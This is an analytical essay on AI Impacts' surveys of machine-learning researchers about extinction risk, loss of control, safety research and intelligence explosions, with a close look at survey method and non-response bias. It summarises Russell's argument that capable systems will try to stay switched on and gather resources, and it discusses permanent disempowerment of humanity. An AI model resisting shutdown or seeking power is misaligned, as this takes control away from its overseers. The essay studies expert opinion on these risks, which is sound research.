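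Sampling error can't account for the fall from 48% to 38%. The margin of error is just under two points for the 2023 figure and about 4.5 points for the difference between the two surveys. If opinion had stayed the same and both samples were random, the chance of a gap this large would be less than 1 in 10,000. Either researchers changed their views or something about the survey changed.

The four added publication venues could have contributed to the fall. Grace and colleagues compared the old and new venues in detail only on the dates of milestones, so answers to the outcome question may still have differed between them. But the difference would have to be very large to explain the whole fall. About 58% of the people in the 2023 survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If 48% of them had still given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone else would have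 to be only 24% to bring the total down to 38%.

Another possible cause is that 179 respondents left the outcome question unanswered in 2022. In 2023 respondents could not continue without answering it, and 97% answered. If those 179 people were less worried than the rest, the 48% was too high. But for the 2022 total to fall to 38%, only about 7% of them could have held the view that 48% of the others held. A smaller difference is more believable but would explain less. If 38% of them had held that view, the 2022 total would have been between 45% and 46%.

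The $50 payment in 2023 probably explains little because, according to Grace, the 2022 team had usually offered money too, including $50 in its final round of invitations.

The order of the questions may matter more. In 2022 respondents reached the outcome question just after estimating how likely HLMI was to make technological progress ten times faster, and how soon machines vastly better than people would follow. In 2023 about half of respondents had instead just rated how much concern 11 possible problems deserved, including deepfakes, economic inequality, loneliness and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. Thinking about very rapid progress may lead people to picture a dramatic future, good or bad, while thinking about problems like deepfakes may make them more inclined to count their worries as "on balance bad".

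This explanation also fits the fall in the mean for extremely good outcomes between 2022 and 2023. Answers fell for both extremes, so respondents had not simply become more hopeful. The explanation is easy to test because AI Impacts chose at random who saw the list of problems. If the list made people more moderate, the half who saw it should have given lower answers for both extremes than the other half.

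Researchers may also have changed their minds. By October 2023 they had spent almost a year with ChatGPT and had seen a loud public argument about extinction. Some may have found the real systems less alarming than they had imagined, or reacted against claims they thought were exaggerated. If so, they became less worried about the outcome while expecting HLMI to arrive more than a decade sooner. Those views are compatible, because shorter timelines don't automatically make researchers more afraid.

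The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in the 2016 survey, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, so 2022 looks like the exception. Experts' views may have temporarily changed after 2016, or the 2022 survey may have drawn unusually high answers from a population whose views had changed less. The median for extremely good outcomes, which had fallen to 10% in 2022, was still 10% in 2023.

The 2024 wave is still unpublished, so 38% is the latest figure from this question. Other evidence suggests that researchers are still worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic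 about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to establish a trend, and a researcher can want a slowdown because of job losses or misinformation while giving extinction no chance.

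## The two new questions about human extinction

Grace wrote in August 2022 that the worst category of the outcome question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", because it could include disasters that humanity would recover from. She added two questions that mention extinction directly.

### The wording and the answers

Both questions began "What probability do you put on" and ended "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species?" They differed only in the cause, which was "future AI advances" in the general extinction question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control question. Neither question had a deadline or told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist.

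AI Impacts repeated both questions in 2023 and added a version of the general question limited to the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues published these results:

| | General extinction question | Loss-of-control question | General question, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, 2022 | 149 | 162 | Not asked |
| Median, 2022 | 5% | 10% | Not asked |
| Mean, 2022 | 15.7% | 20.5% | Not asked |
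| Answers, 2023 | 1,321 | 661 | 655 |
| Median, 2023 | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Mean, 2023 | 16.2% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| Share giving at least 10%, 2023 | 47% | 51% | 41% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In both years, the middle half of the answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more. For the loss-of-control question, the middle half spanned 29 points, so at least a quarter answered 29% or more.

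### Why the narrower event had the higher median

In 2022, the median answer to the general question about extinction was half the median answer to the question about loss of control. The general answer should be at least as high, because the general question covers loss of control as well as other ways that AI could cause extinction. For example, a government could use a perfectly obedient AI system to design a virus, and then release the virus by accident.

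Nobody saw both questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the two random groups should have had similar opinions. On its results page, AI Impacts suggested noise and the representativeness heuristic as explanations.

The difference in medians could easily be due to noise, because respondents gave round numbers, which make the median land on either 5% or 10%. If exactly half of all researchers would answer at least 10% to either question, each group's median would be equally likely to be 5% or 10%. The general question would then get a median of 5% and the loss-of-control question 10% about a quarter of the time.

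In 2023, 47% of people gave a probability of at least 10% on the general question, and 51% did on the loss-of-control question. Because the first share is just under half and the second is just over, the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the loss-of-control question. A similarly small difference in shares may explain why people who had studied in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction questions in 2023, while the medians for Europe and North America were 5%.

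The means, which are less sensitive to round numbers, were also in the wrong order. In 2022 the loss-of-control mean was 4.8 points higher. If researchers gave both events the same probability, a gap at least that large would occur in about one in 12 surveys, so the 2022 data alone are weak evidence of a real difference. In 2023, with much larger groups, the loss-of-control mean was again higher, by 3.2 points. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 surveys, so noise is no longer a good explanation for the whole difference.

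The real discrepancy may be larger than 3.2 points, because researchers who see some risk from misuse or war should give a lower answer about loss of control than about AI in general. If they thought a quarter of the total risk came from misuse or war, a mean of 16% for AI in general would imply about 12% for loss of control, but the actual mean was 19%.

The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. It can make a detailed story seem more probable than a broader event that includes it. For example, one group of people might give a company a 5% chance of going bankrupt next year, while another group gives it a 10% chance of going bankrupt because its founder is arrested for fraud. "Future AI advances" is vague, whereas machines that nobody can control are familiar from films and from arguments about AI safety. In AI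 Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, the extinction questions also come straight after the safety questions, which include Russell's passage about machines that pursue the wrong goal. If respondents saw the questions in that order, some had just read a story that fits the loss-of-control question well.

The loss-of-control question is also harder to read. Someone in a hurry might instead estimate the probability that people lose control of AI, whether or not extinction follows, or the probability of extinction if they do. Either misreading would usually give a higher number than the intended reading. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which should reveal common misunderstandings but could miss occasional ones.

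Both explanations predict the same result, so the existing answers don't show which is right. AI Impacts could ask a new group to estimate the general risk first and then say how much of it comes from loss of control. This would make clear how the two events are related. If the loss-of-control figure then fell well below 10%, the higher median would look like an effect of the wording.

### What the 2023 answers add

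The version of the question with a 100-year limit had a slightly lower mean than the version without one (14.4% against 16.2%) and a smaller share of answers of at least 10%. This is consistent, because an event can't be more likely to happen within 100 years than to happen at all. If the means are taken literally, researchers expected almost nine-tenths of the risk to fall within the next century, although some may have paid little attention to the limit.

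In her FAQ, Grace uses the different versions of the question to argue that the typical researcher puts the general risk at 5% or more. If one group gives at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, and another gives at least 5% to extinction through loss of control, the whole population should give at least 5% to extinction from AI by any means and at any time. This assumes that the answers are consistent across groups. By the same reasoning, the loss-of-control median implies a general risk of at least 10%, but the people who answered the general question had a median of 5%, so their answers are better evidence for the 5% figure.

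The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome on the outcome question fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, but answers to the repeated extinction questions suggest that researchers did not become much less afraid of extinction. The mean for the general extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The margin of error on that change is about 3.8 points, so a fall of five points is unlikely. The loss-of-control mean fell by about one point, with a margin of 4.5. The drop on the outcome question therefore probably has more to do with how people used its five categories, perhaps because of the questions that came before it.

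### How the extinction answers compare with "extremely bad"

In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace guesses from the similar medians that much of the "extremely bad" category refers to disasters on the scale of extinction. This is reasonable for 2022, when the means were also fairly close, at 14% for an extremely bad outcome and 15.7% for the general extinction question. In 2023, nearly everyone who answered the outcome question also answered one of the three extinction questions. On average, they gave an extremely bad outcome a 9% chance, but gave extinction or disempowerment a 14% to 19% chance, depending on the version of the question. If extinction and disempowerment are among the extremely bad outcomes, they should not get a higher probability than the whole category.

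Part of the gap could exist because the extinction questions include catastrophes caused by systems weaker than HLMI and the outcome question does not. But the outcome question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should raise the answers of anyone who doubts that it will.

The format may matter more. On the outcome question, respondents must divide 100% among five categories, so each point given to the worst one has to come from the other four. The extinction questions each have a single box, so respondents don't have to think about what else might happen. Respondents may also have disagreed with the survey team about whether permanent disempowerment is always extremely bad.

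### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

The extinction questions combine human extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never again decide what happens to them. Someone who gives 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment would write 10%, and so would someone who gives the reverse, so the published answers don't show which outcome a respondent considered more likely.

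Grace explains in the FAQ that she chose the broader wording because she was interested in any future that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. The combination makes sense for that purpose, but it means that "researchers give a 5% chance of human extinction" is not an accurate summary. She concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the answer, partly because AI researchers often seem more concerned about other problems. She adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may make people think of different causes, such as an engineered virus for extinction and a gradual transfer of power to machines for disempowerment.

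Respondents could also reasonably disagree about what counts as "disempowerment of the human species." Under a permanent dictatorship, for example, most people would be powerless, but a human would still be in charge.

Another difficult case is a future in which AI systems run the economy and the government so well that people live long and pleasant lives, but nobody could ever take back control. A respondent could call this permanent disempowerment on the extinction question and "on balance good" on the outcome question. They would then give a higher answer on the extinction question without being inconsistent, which may account for part of the gap in 2023.

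The distinction between extinction and disempowerment matters for deciding what to do. Stockpiles of vaccines or remote shelters might help some people survive a catastrophe, but they would not prevent a slow loss of power. Separate answer boxes for extinction and for disempowerment without extinction would have preserved this distinction and still allowed AI Impacts to add the answers together.

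### Whether 5% means 5%

Few people need to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and the percent sign after the questionnaire's answer box encourages whole numbers. An answer of 5% could therefore mean that the respondent thinks something is unlikely but not ridiculous.

A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute is the main evidence that people may mean a far smaller probability than the percentage they give. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up that used the "1 in X" format, participants first saw ten example probabilities, from a coin landing on tails to a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

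Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cited the first of these drops, by a factor of 750,000, as proof that the way a question is presented can enormously bias the answers. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel's report, replied under the post that this was mainly a problem of measuring very low probabilities, not the general effect of phrasing. This distinction doesn't show whether the AI Impacts answers are safe from this bias, because the probability of extinction from AI may or may not be very low.

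The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which change lowered the estimates. Someone who has just read about odds of 1 in 10 million may feel that 1 in 100 is far too high for anything unusual. Another experiment could separate the two effects by giving some people the examples with a percentage box and others the "1 in X" format without examples.

The lower numbers may not be more accurate either. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against using the "1 in X" format to compare risks, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500, since 700 is the larger number. But it recommends frequencies over percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. People may grasp the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 30 million no better than the difference between 1% and 5%.

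In her October 2025 reply, Grace points out that the effect has been seen only once, as far as she knows. If examples of rare events made people lower their estimates and keep them low, she would expect researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk to give lower numbers, because they would already have come across such examples. But their median on the 2023 extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

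Worry may be why some people think about the subject so much, which weakens this argument. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this in the journal paper, where they also report that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 5% median they give elsewhere for people who had thought more. The 9% median is the safer figure to use.

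Her stronger point is that people who write 10% or 50% can hardly mean a tiny chance. If everyone who wrote 5% or less on the general extinction question in 2023 really meant zero, the median would fall to zero, but the mean would fall only from 16.2% to about 13.5%, and the share giving at least 10% would still be 47%. The objection therefore seriously weakens the medians of 5%, but it weakens the finding that nearly half of researchers see a substantial risk much less.

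That defence works only if the people who answered 10% or more meant it. Even a much weaker effect among researchers would matter. If the examples and new format lowered researchers' answers by a factor only a thousandth as large as the one for AI in the public survey, an answer of 5% would still fall to about 1 in 12,000. Only an experiment on researchers can rule out such an effect.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

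The Forecasting Research Institute also collected estimates from people who spent months on the question. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, so it overlapped with the AI Impacts survey. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on particular risks, and they earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. These are their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them:

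| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The closest comparison in the AI Impacts surveys is the 2023 question about the next 100 years, which had a median of 5%. That question covered about 20 more years and counted permanent disempowerment, so its answers should be somewhat higher than the tournament's. The AI experts' 3% therefore fits well with the survey, although the group was small and the interval around their estimate is wide enough to fit many other figures.

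The superforecasters' median is about an eighth of the AI experts', which looks like a real difference of opinion about AI. Careless answers from the experts could also explain the gap, since superforecasters are used to working with probabilities below 1%, but the experts had plenty of time to correct their answers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

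Their record so far doesn't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 short-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that participants' accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued, so a forecaster could do well by expecting little to change. Extinction from AI would be a sharp break with the past, and these questions offer little evidence about who would foresee one.

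## Views on safety research and on an intelligence explosion

The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, the clearest change of opinion in the survey. Their median estimate of the risk from AI was the same in both years.

### The priority of safety research

AI Impacts defined AI safety research as any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The definition excludes safety gains that come from greater capability, such as preventing accidents by teaching a self-driving car to recognise cyclists. The questionnaire's examples of safety research were making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and policy research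 on how the public can benefit most from AI.

Respondents then said how much society should prioritise this research compared with how much it currently does.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

If opinion had not changed, samples of 167 and 263 people would show a 20-point rise less than once in 10,000 surveys. The published figures vary by a point or two (the journal paper gives 68% for 2022, and the original paper on the 2016 survey gives 48%), but this does not affect the conclusion.

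The share answering "more" didn't change, while "much more" rose by 19 points and "about the same" fell by 18. The simplest explanation is that many answers moved up one step, so "more" gained about as many people as it lost.

Respondents judged priority relative to the current level, so growth in safety research could hide part of the change in opinion. But the rest of AI research had grown too, so if respondents thought of priority as safety's share of all AI research, the level they were comparing against may not have risen much.

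The 69% of respondents who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more were not necessarily worried about extinction, because the survey's definition of that research was so broad. A researcher who only wanted hospitals to understand why a diagnostic program made a mistake could answer "much more". Respondents also did not have to consider what society should do less of, which made it easier to support more safety research.

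Support was about the same in 2023, when 70% of 1,329 respondents wanted more safety research. Half of the respondents saw a fifth example, about bias in AI models, and Grace and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference to the answers. Wanting more safety research is different from wanting slower progress. In 2023, slightly more people preferred faster progress (39%) than slower (35%). If the people who answered the two questions were similar, at least half of those who wanted more safety research did not prefer a slowdown.

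### Russell's argument

A separate set of questions began with a passage that Stuart Russell wrote in 2014. He argued that the danger of advanced AI comes from its ability to make decisions that achieve its goal, not from machines becoming conscious. People find it very hard to write down everything they value, so the goal will probably leave something out. A capable system will also try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

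Russell put the first problem in mathematical terms. If a system controls *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a system managing a farm with the sole goal of growing as much wheat as possible would drain the nearby river if that added even 0.1% to the harvest, because its goal does not include the river's water level. It would do this without malice and without misunderstanding its instructions. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

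Respondents rated how important this problem is, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on now. The figures for the 2016 survey come from Grace and colleagues' paper on it.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important problems in the field | 39% | 58% |
| Harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
| More or much more valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | 27% |
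| Less or much less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% |

In all of these answers, respondents took the problem more seriously than before. The share calling it "among the most important problems in the field" rose from 5% to 21%. It fell to 13% in 2023, although 54% still called the problem at least very important.

Respondents may have accepted the first part of the argument more readily than the second. A researcher can agree that a badly chosen goal would cause harm while doubting that the system would also try to stop people from switching it off. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median answer below an even chance.

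### Why an important problem might not be worth working on today

In 2022, more than twice as many respondents called the problem very important as thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because most of the importance scale doesn't compare the problem with others. Someone who thinks AI has ten very important problems can't consistently think that each is more valuable to work on than the other nine. Only the top answer on the importance scale ranks the problem against the rest of the field, and the 21% who chose it are close to the 27% who thought the work more valuable.

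A problem's difficulty also lowers the value of working on it. If Russell's problem is twice as important as another one, but a year of research on it makes only a third as much progress, that year is worth two-thirds as much as a year spent on the other problem. Some respondents probably reasoned like this, since 57% called the problem harder than others in AI.

The question's use of the word "today" may be another reason. Russell's argument is about highly advanced AI, and a researcher who expects such systems in the 2060s may prefer to wait until there is something to experiment on. If this were the main reason, respondents should have rated the work noticeably higher in 2023, when the HLMI forecast moved 12 or 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues report that respondents that year still did not generally rate it above work on other problems. This is weak evidence against the explanation,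 since the new forecast of 2047 was still a long way off. The public data would allow a better test, because some of the same people also gave a date for HLMI. If waiting is the reason, those who gave early dates should value the work more.

The low rating for the value of working on Russell's problem today is also compatible with 69% of respondents wanting more safety research. Safety research includes much besides Russell's problem, and a neglected subject can deserve more effort than it gets without being a better use of time than the average problem in AI.

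### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in AI progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research. Better systems would do faster research, which would produce still better systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI systems take a year to double the speed of research.

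- If the next doubling needs the same amount of research, the faster systems finish it in six months and the one after that in three, so research becomes ten times faster in under two years.
- If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, every one takes a year, and the tenfold increase takes a little over three years.
- If each doubling needs four times as much research, the doublings take one year, two years, four years and so on, and the tenfold increase takes more than nine years.

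AI Impacts asked three questions about this. Two of them told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, and asked for the chance of an event within two years and within thirty years of its arrival. These are the median answers:

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster (for example, tenfold) within 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
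| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

The medians in 2023 were the same as in 2022, but respondents disagreed widely. In 2016, for example, the middle half of answers on the probability of a dramatic speed-up within two years ranged from 5% to 50%.

The typical respondent therefore expected machines to transform the pace of technological progress eventually, but probably not immediately. The 60% is surprisingly low because the question's definition of "vastly better" included "vastly cheaper". If the cost of running HLMI halved every three years, it would fall about a thousandfold in thirty years, which would meet the definition without any gain in ability. Many respondents were probably thinking only about ability.

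The third question described the feedback loop and asked whether the argument for it was "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
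| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

In 2022, 54% gave the argument at least a roughly even chance, up from 51% in the earlier survey. This three-point change would be within the margin of error even if everyone who took either survey had answered the question. Only 33% called the argument likely or quite likely, while 46% called it unlikely or quite unlikely, so most respondents did not consider it likely. The argument is also only that the loop "could" have this effect, so some respondents who accepted it may not have expected it to happen.

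Researchers became much more supportive of safety research while their views on an intelligence explosion hardly changed, so growing belief in an explosion can't explain the increased support.

The first two questions cover only the period after HLMI, a limitation that matters more now than it did in 2022. The feedback loop needs only machines that can do AI research, and these might arrive years before robots can do physical tasks such as folding a shirt. Respondents in 2022 expected AI researchers to become automatable after HLMI. A researcher who expects the acceleration to come first and to bring about HLMI cannot express that view in answering these questions.

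### Concerns and misunderstandings

AI Impacts also asked some respondents to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research". In 2022, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 48% "to a large extent", a total of 59%. Another 25% said "somewhat", and 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". In 2023, the top two answers totaled 55%.

Of those who answered the question about misunderstandings, 59% blamed other people's concerns largely on them, which seems odd given respondents' own estimates of the risk. Three-quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 0% chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%. If those who answered the question about misunderstandings were typical, at least 34% of respondents both blamed other people's concerns largely on misunderstandings and saw some risk of an extremely bad outcome themselves (59% plus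 75% is 34 points more than 100%). By the same arithmetic, at least 7% held that view and put the risk at 10% or more. The true overlaps could be much larger.

The two views are compatible. "People" probably made many respondents think of the general public, whose worries may come from films about robots that become conscious and hate their makers. Russell rejects this picture too before describing a danger he considers real, and a researcher could agree with him on both points.

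The question was also one-sided, because AI Impacts did not ask how far people's lack of concern is due to misunderstandings. Some respondents might have answered "to a large extent" to that too. The 59% is good evidence that researchers think the public understands AI badly, but poor evidence that they think the risk is imaginary. The public data could show whether respondents who blamed misunderstandings for people's concerns gave lower risk estimates.

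### Attitudes to automated AI research since 2023

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth. The most common reason for doubt, raised in 11 interviews, was a shortage of computing power.

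The difference between the 20 out of 25 and the survey's percentages is not evidence of a trend. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers on self-improvement, related workshops or personal contacts, and people who study a subject are more likely to think it matters.

The interviewees' reasons are more useful than the totals. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen rapid progress firsthand, but people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, which have a financial interest in optimism. This division affects how the 2022 results should be interpreted,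 because academics may make up most of the population surveyed. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia.

The premise of the 2022 question has since become much less hypothetical. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist whom AI Impacts thanked for taking part in the 2022 survey, wrote in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement had been an abstract, futuristic idea "until recently". He argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) that current systems make it plausible, but that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about its likely results. A literature review, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds that systems can train themselves well in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but do worse where it can't. That fits the interviewees' suspicion that choosing good research questions will be the hard part.

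In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that development deliberately, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The concern extends well beyond a few individuals, but the petition doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree.

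## Whether the people who did not answer could change the result

Of the researchers who answered the question, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but 83% of those AI Impacts contacted never responded to the survey. The organisers have well-known ties to the AI safety community, so researchers who shared their concern may have been more willing to spend fifteen minutes on the survey than those who found the subject silly. If enough researchers did this, the survey reported the opinions of worried researchers as those of the whole field.

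A commenter called "lilly" made this objection to the 2023 survey in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), adding that JAMA, a leading medical journal, asks for response rates above 60%. Grace and colleagues reply that low rates are normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. This comparison is more favorable to the 2023 survey, which went to 20,000 addresses, than to the 2022 survey, which went to 4,271 people and had a 17% response rate. Even a normal response rate doesn't show that the respondents are typical of the people invited.

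### The widest possible range

About 268 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2022, and 291 gave it less. The answers of the other 3,712 people contacted are unknown. If a share *q* of them would have given at least 10%, the share among everyone contacted is (268 + 3,712*q*) / 4,271, which ranges from 6% if none of them would have to 93% if all of them would have.

Neither end of the range is believable. The true figure could be 6% only if every worried researcher answered, and 93% only if every unworried researcher did. People ignore surveys for many reasons unrelated to AI, so many researchers in both groups must have ignored this one. But the 559 answers would be the same whatever the value of *q*, so we can't use them to tell where in the range the true figure is.

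It helps to ask how much readier to answer the worried researchers would have to be. In this table, "worried" means anyone who would give at least 10%:

| Worried researchers' readiness to answer, compared with the rest | True share who are worried | Worried who answered | Others who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 58% | 11% | 16% |
| Equally likely | 48% | 13% | 13% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 38% | 16% | 11% |
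| Twice as likely | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| Three times as likely | 23% | 27% | 9% |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did a similar calculation for 2023 in reply to lilly. He thought a threefold difference in response rates was implausibly large, and even a twofold one surprising, for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. He argued that if one loosely related opinion could double the response rate, many other opinions and traits should have equally large effects, but they can't all have effects that large. He settled on a 1.5-fold difference, roughly the same as between academia and industry or between junior and senior authors. He also allowed for a bias in either direction.

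For 2022, that would put the true share between 38% and 58%. The 1.5 is an informed guess, since a person's job is a different kind of thing from their opinion on the survey's subject. Even with a threefold difference, nearly a quarter of researchers would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

The median of 5% is more sensitive to who answered. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If people with that view were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be below half and the true median below 5%. A bias that Christiano considered ordinary could therefore change the median, so the median has to be defended separately.

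### People who started and then stopped

Some of the missing people never began the survey, while others left partway through or skipped questions. In AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, Grace defends the survey well against concerns about the second group, at least for 2023. That year, 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. She calculates that the median answer to the extinction questions would still be 5% even if the people who left or skipped them were the least worried of all.

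This argument does not apply to 2022, when 179 of the 738 respondents did not answer the outcome question. Among those who did, 48% gave at least 10%. If all 179 would have given less than 10%, the share among all 738 respondents would be 36%. If all 179 would have given at least 10%, it would be 61%. In the first case, the median could fall as far as the answer that now ranks about a third of the way up from the lowest, which is above zero but may be below 5%.

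Such an extreme case is unlikely, given when people left the survey. In AI Impacts' questionnaire, the outcome question is in the third of seven blocks, and no earlier block mentions extinction. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it. If that was true in 2022, at most about 62 of the 179 had seen the outcome question. The other 117 or more left while forecasting HLMI, the automation of jobs or an intelligence explosion, so the outcome question can't have been their reason for leaving. But someone who thinks HLMI is a fantasy might well give up during those first two blocks, and such people are probably less worried than average.

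### What the 2022 invitation revealed

Opinions about AI risk could have kept researchers from starting the survey only if they knew it would cover risk. The 2022 invitation described the topic in very broad terms and did not mention risk, according to Grace's March 2023 post for AI Impacts. One of the organisers added in the comments that it had not mentioned artificial general intelligence or timelines either. The invitation linked to the Google Scholar page for the 2016 survey, which does not mention extinction. The opening of the questionnaire described it as "a study of progress in artificial intelligence".

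The 2022 survey was less vulnerable than the 2023 one to people deciding whether to respond based on what they expected it to ask. By October 2023, newspapers had quoted the 48% figure many times, so more recipients could have guessed what the survey would cover.

The people invited could also have recognised the organisers. When Grace (2022) announced the first results, a reader noticed that the survey prominently displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The logo could have affected who took part, but Zach Stein-Perlman, who had analysed the data, replied in the thread, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), that there was no good way to determine the bias from one logo.

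Grace has since reported that in 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none. The logo combinations all got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she sent tiny batches and changed other parts of the email at the same time.

Response rates can also miss a change in who takes part. If the MIRI logo persuaded ten worried researchers to take part and put off ten sceptics, the response rate would stay the same while the answers became more worried. Comparing the answers given under each logo would be more informative, although batches that small could reveal only a very large effect.

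### Payment and reminders

The organiser who described the 2022 invitation doubted that payment had made much difference to the response rate that year, and concluded that it had probably not reduced any bias. Payment is supposed to reduce bias by giving people a reason to respond that is unrelated to their views.

Better evidence comes from 2023, when AI Impacts offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. Offering more may not raise the rate further. In January 2024 Grace wrote that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

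Reminders raised the response rate in 2022 from 8% or 9% to about 17%. About half of the respondents therefore answered only after a reminder, which makes them more like the people who never answered. If these late respondents were less worried than the early ones, the people who never answered were probably less worried still. AI Impacts could check whether the late respondents were less worried, since the survey software recorded when people responded.

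### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Another way to look for bias is to collect public information about people who did not answer. AI Impacts did this for the 2016 and 2023 surveys. In 2023 it compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents:

| Group | How common among respondents |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents |

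Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

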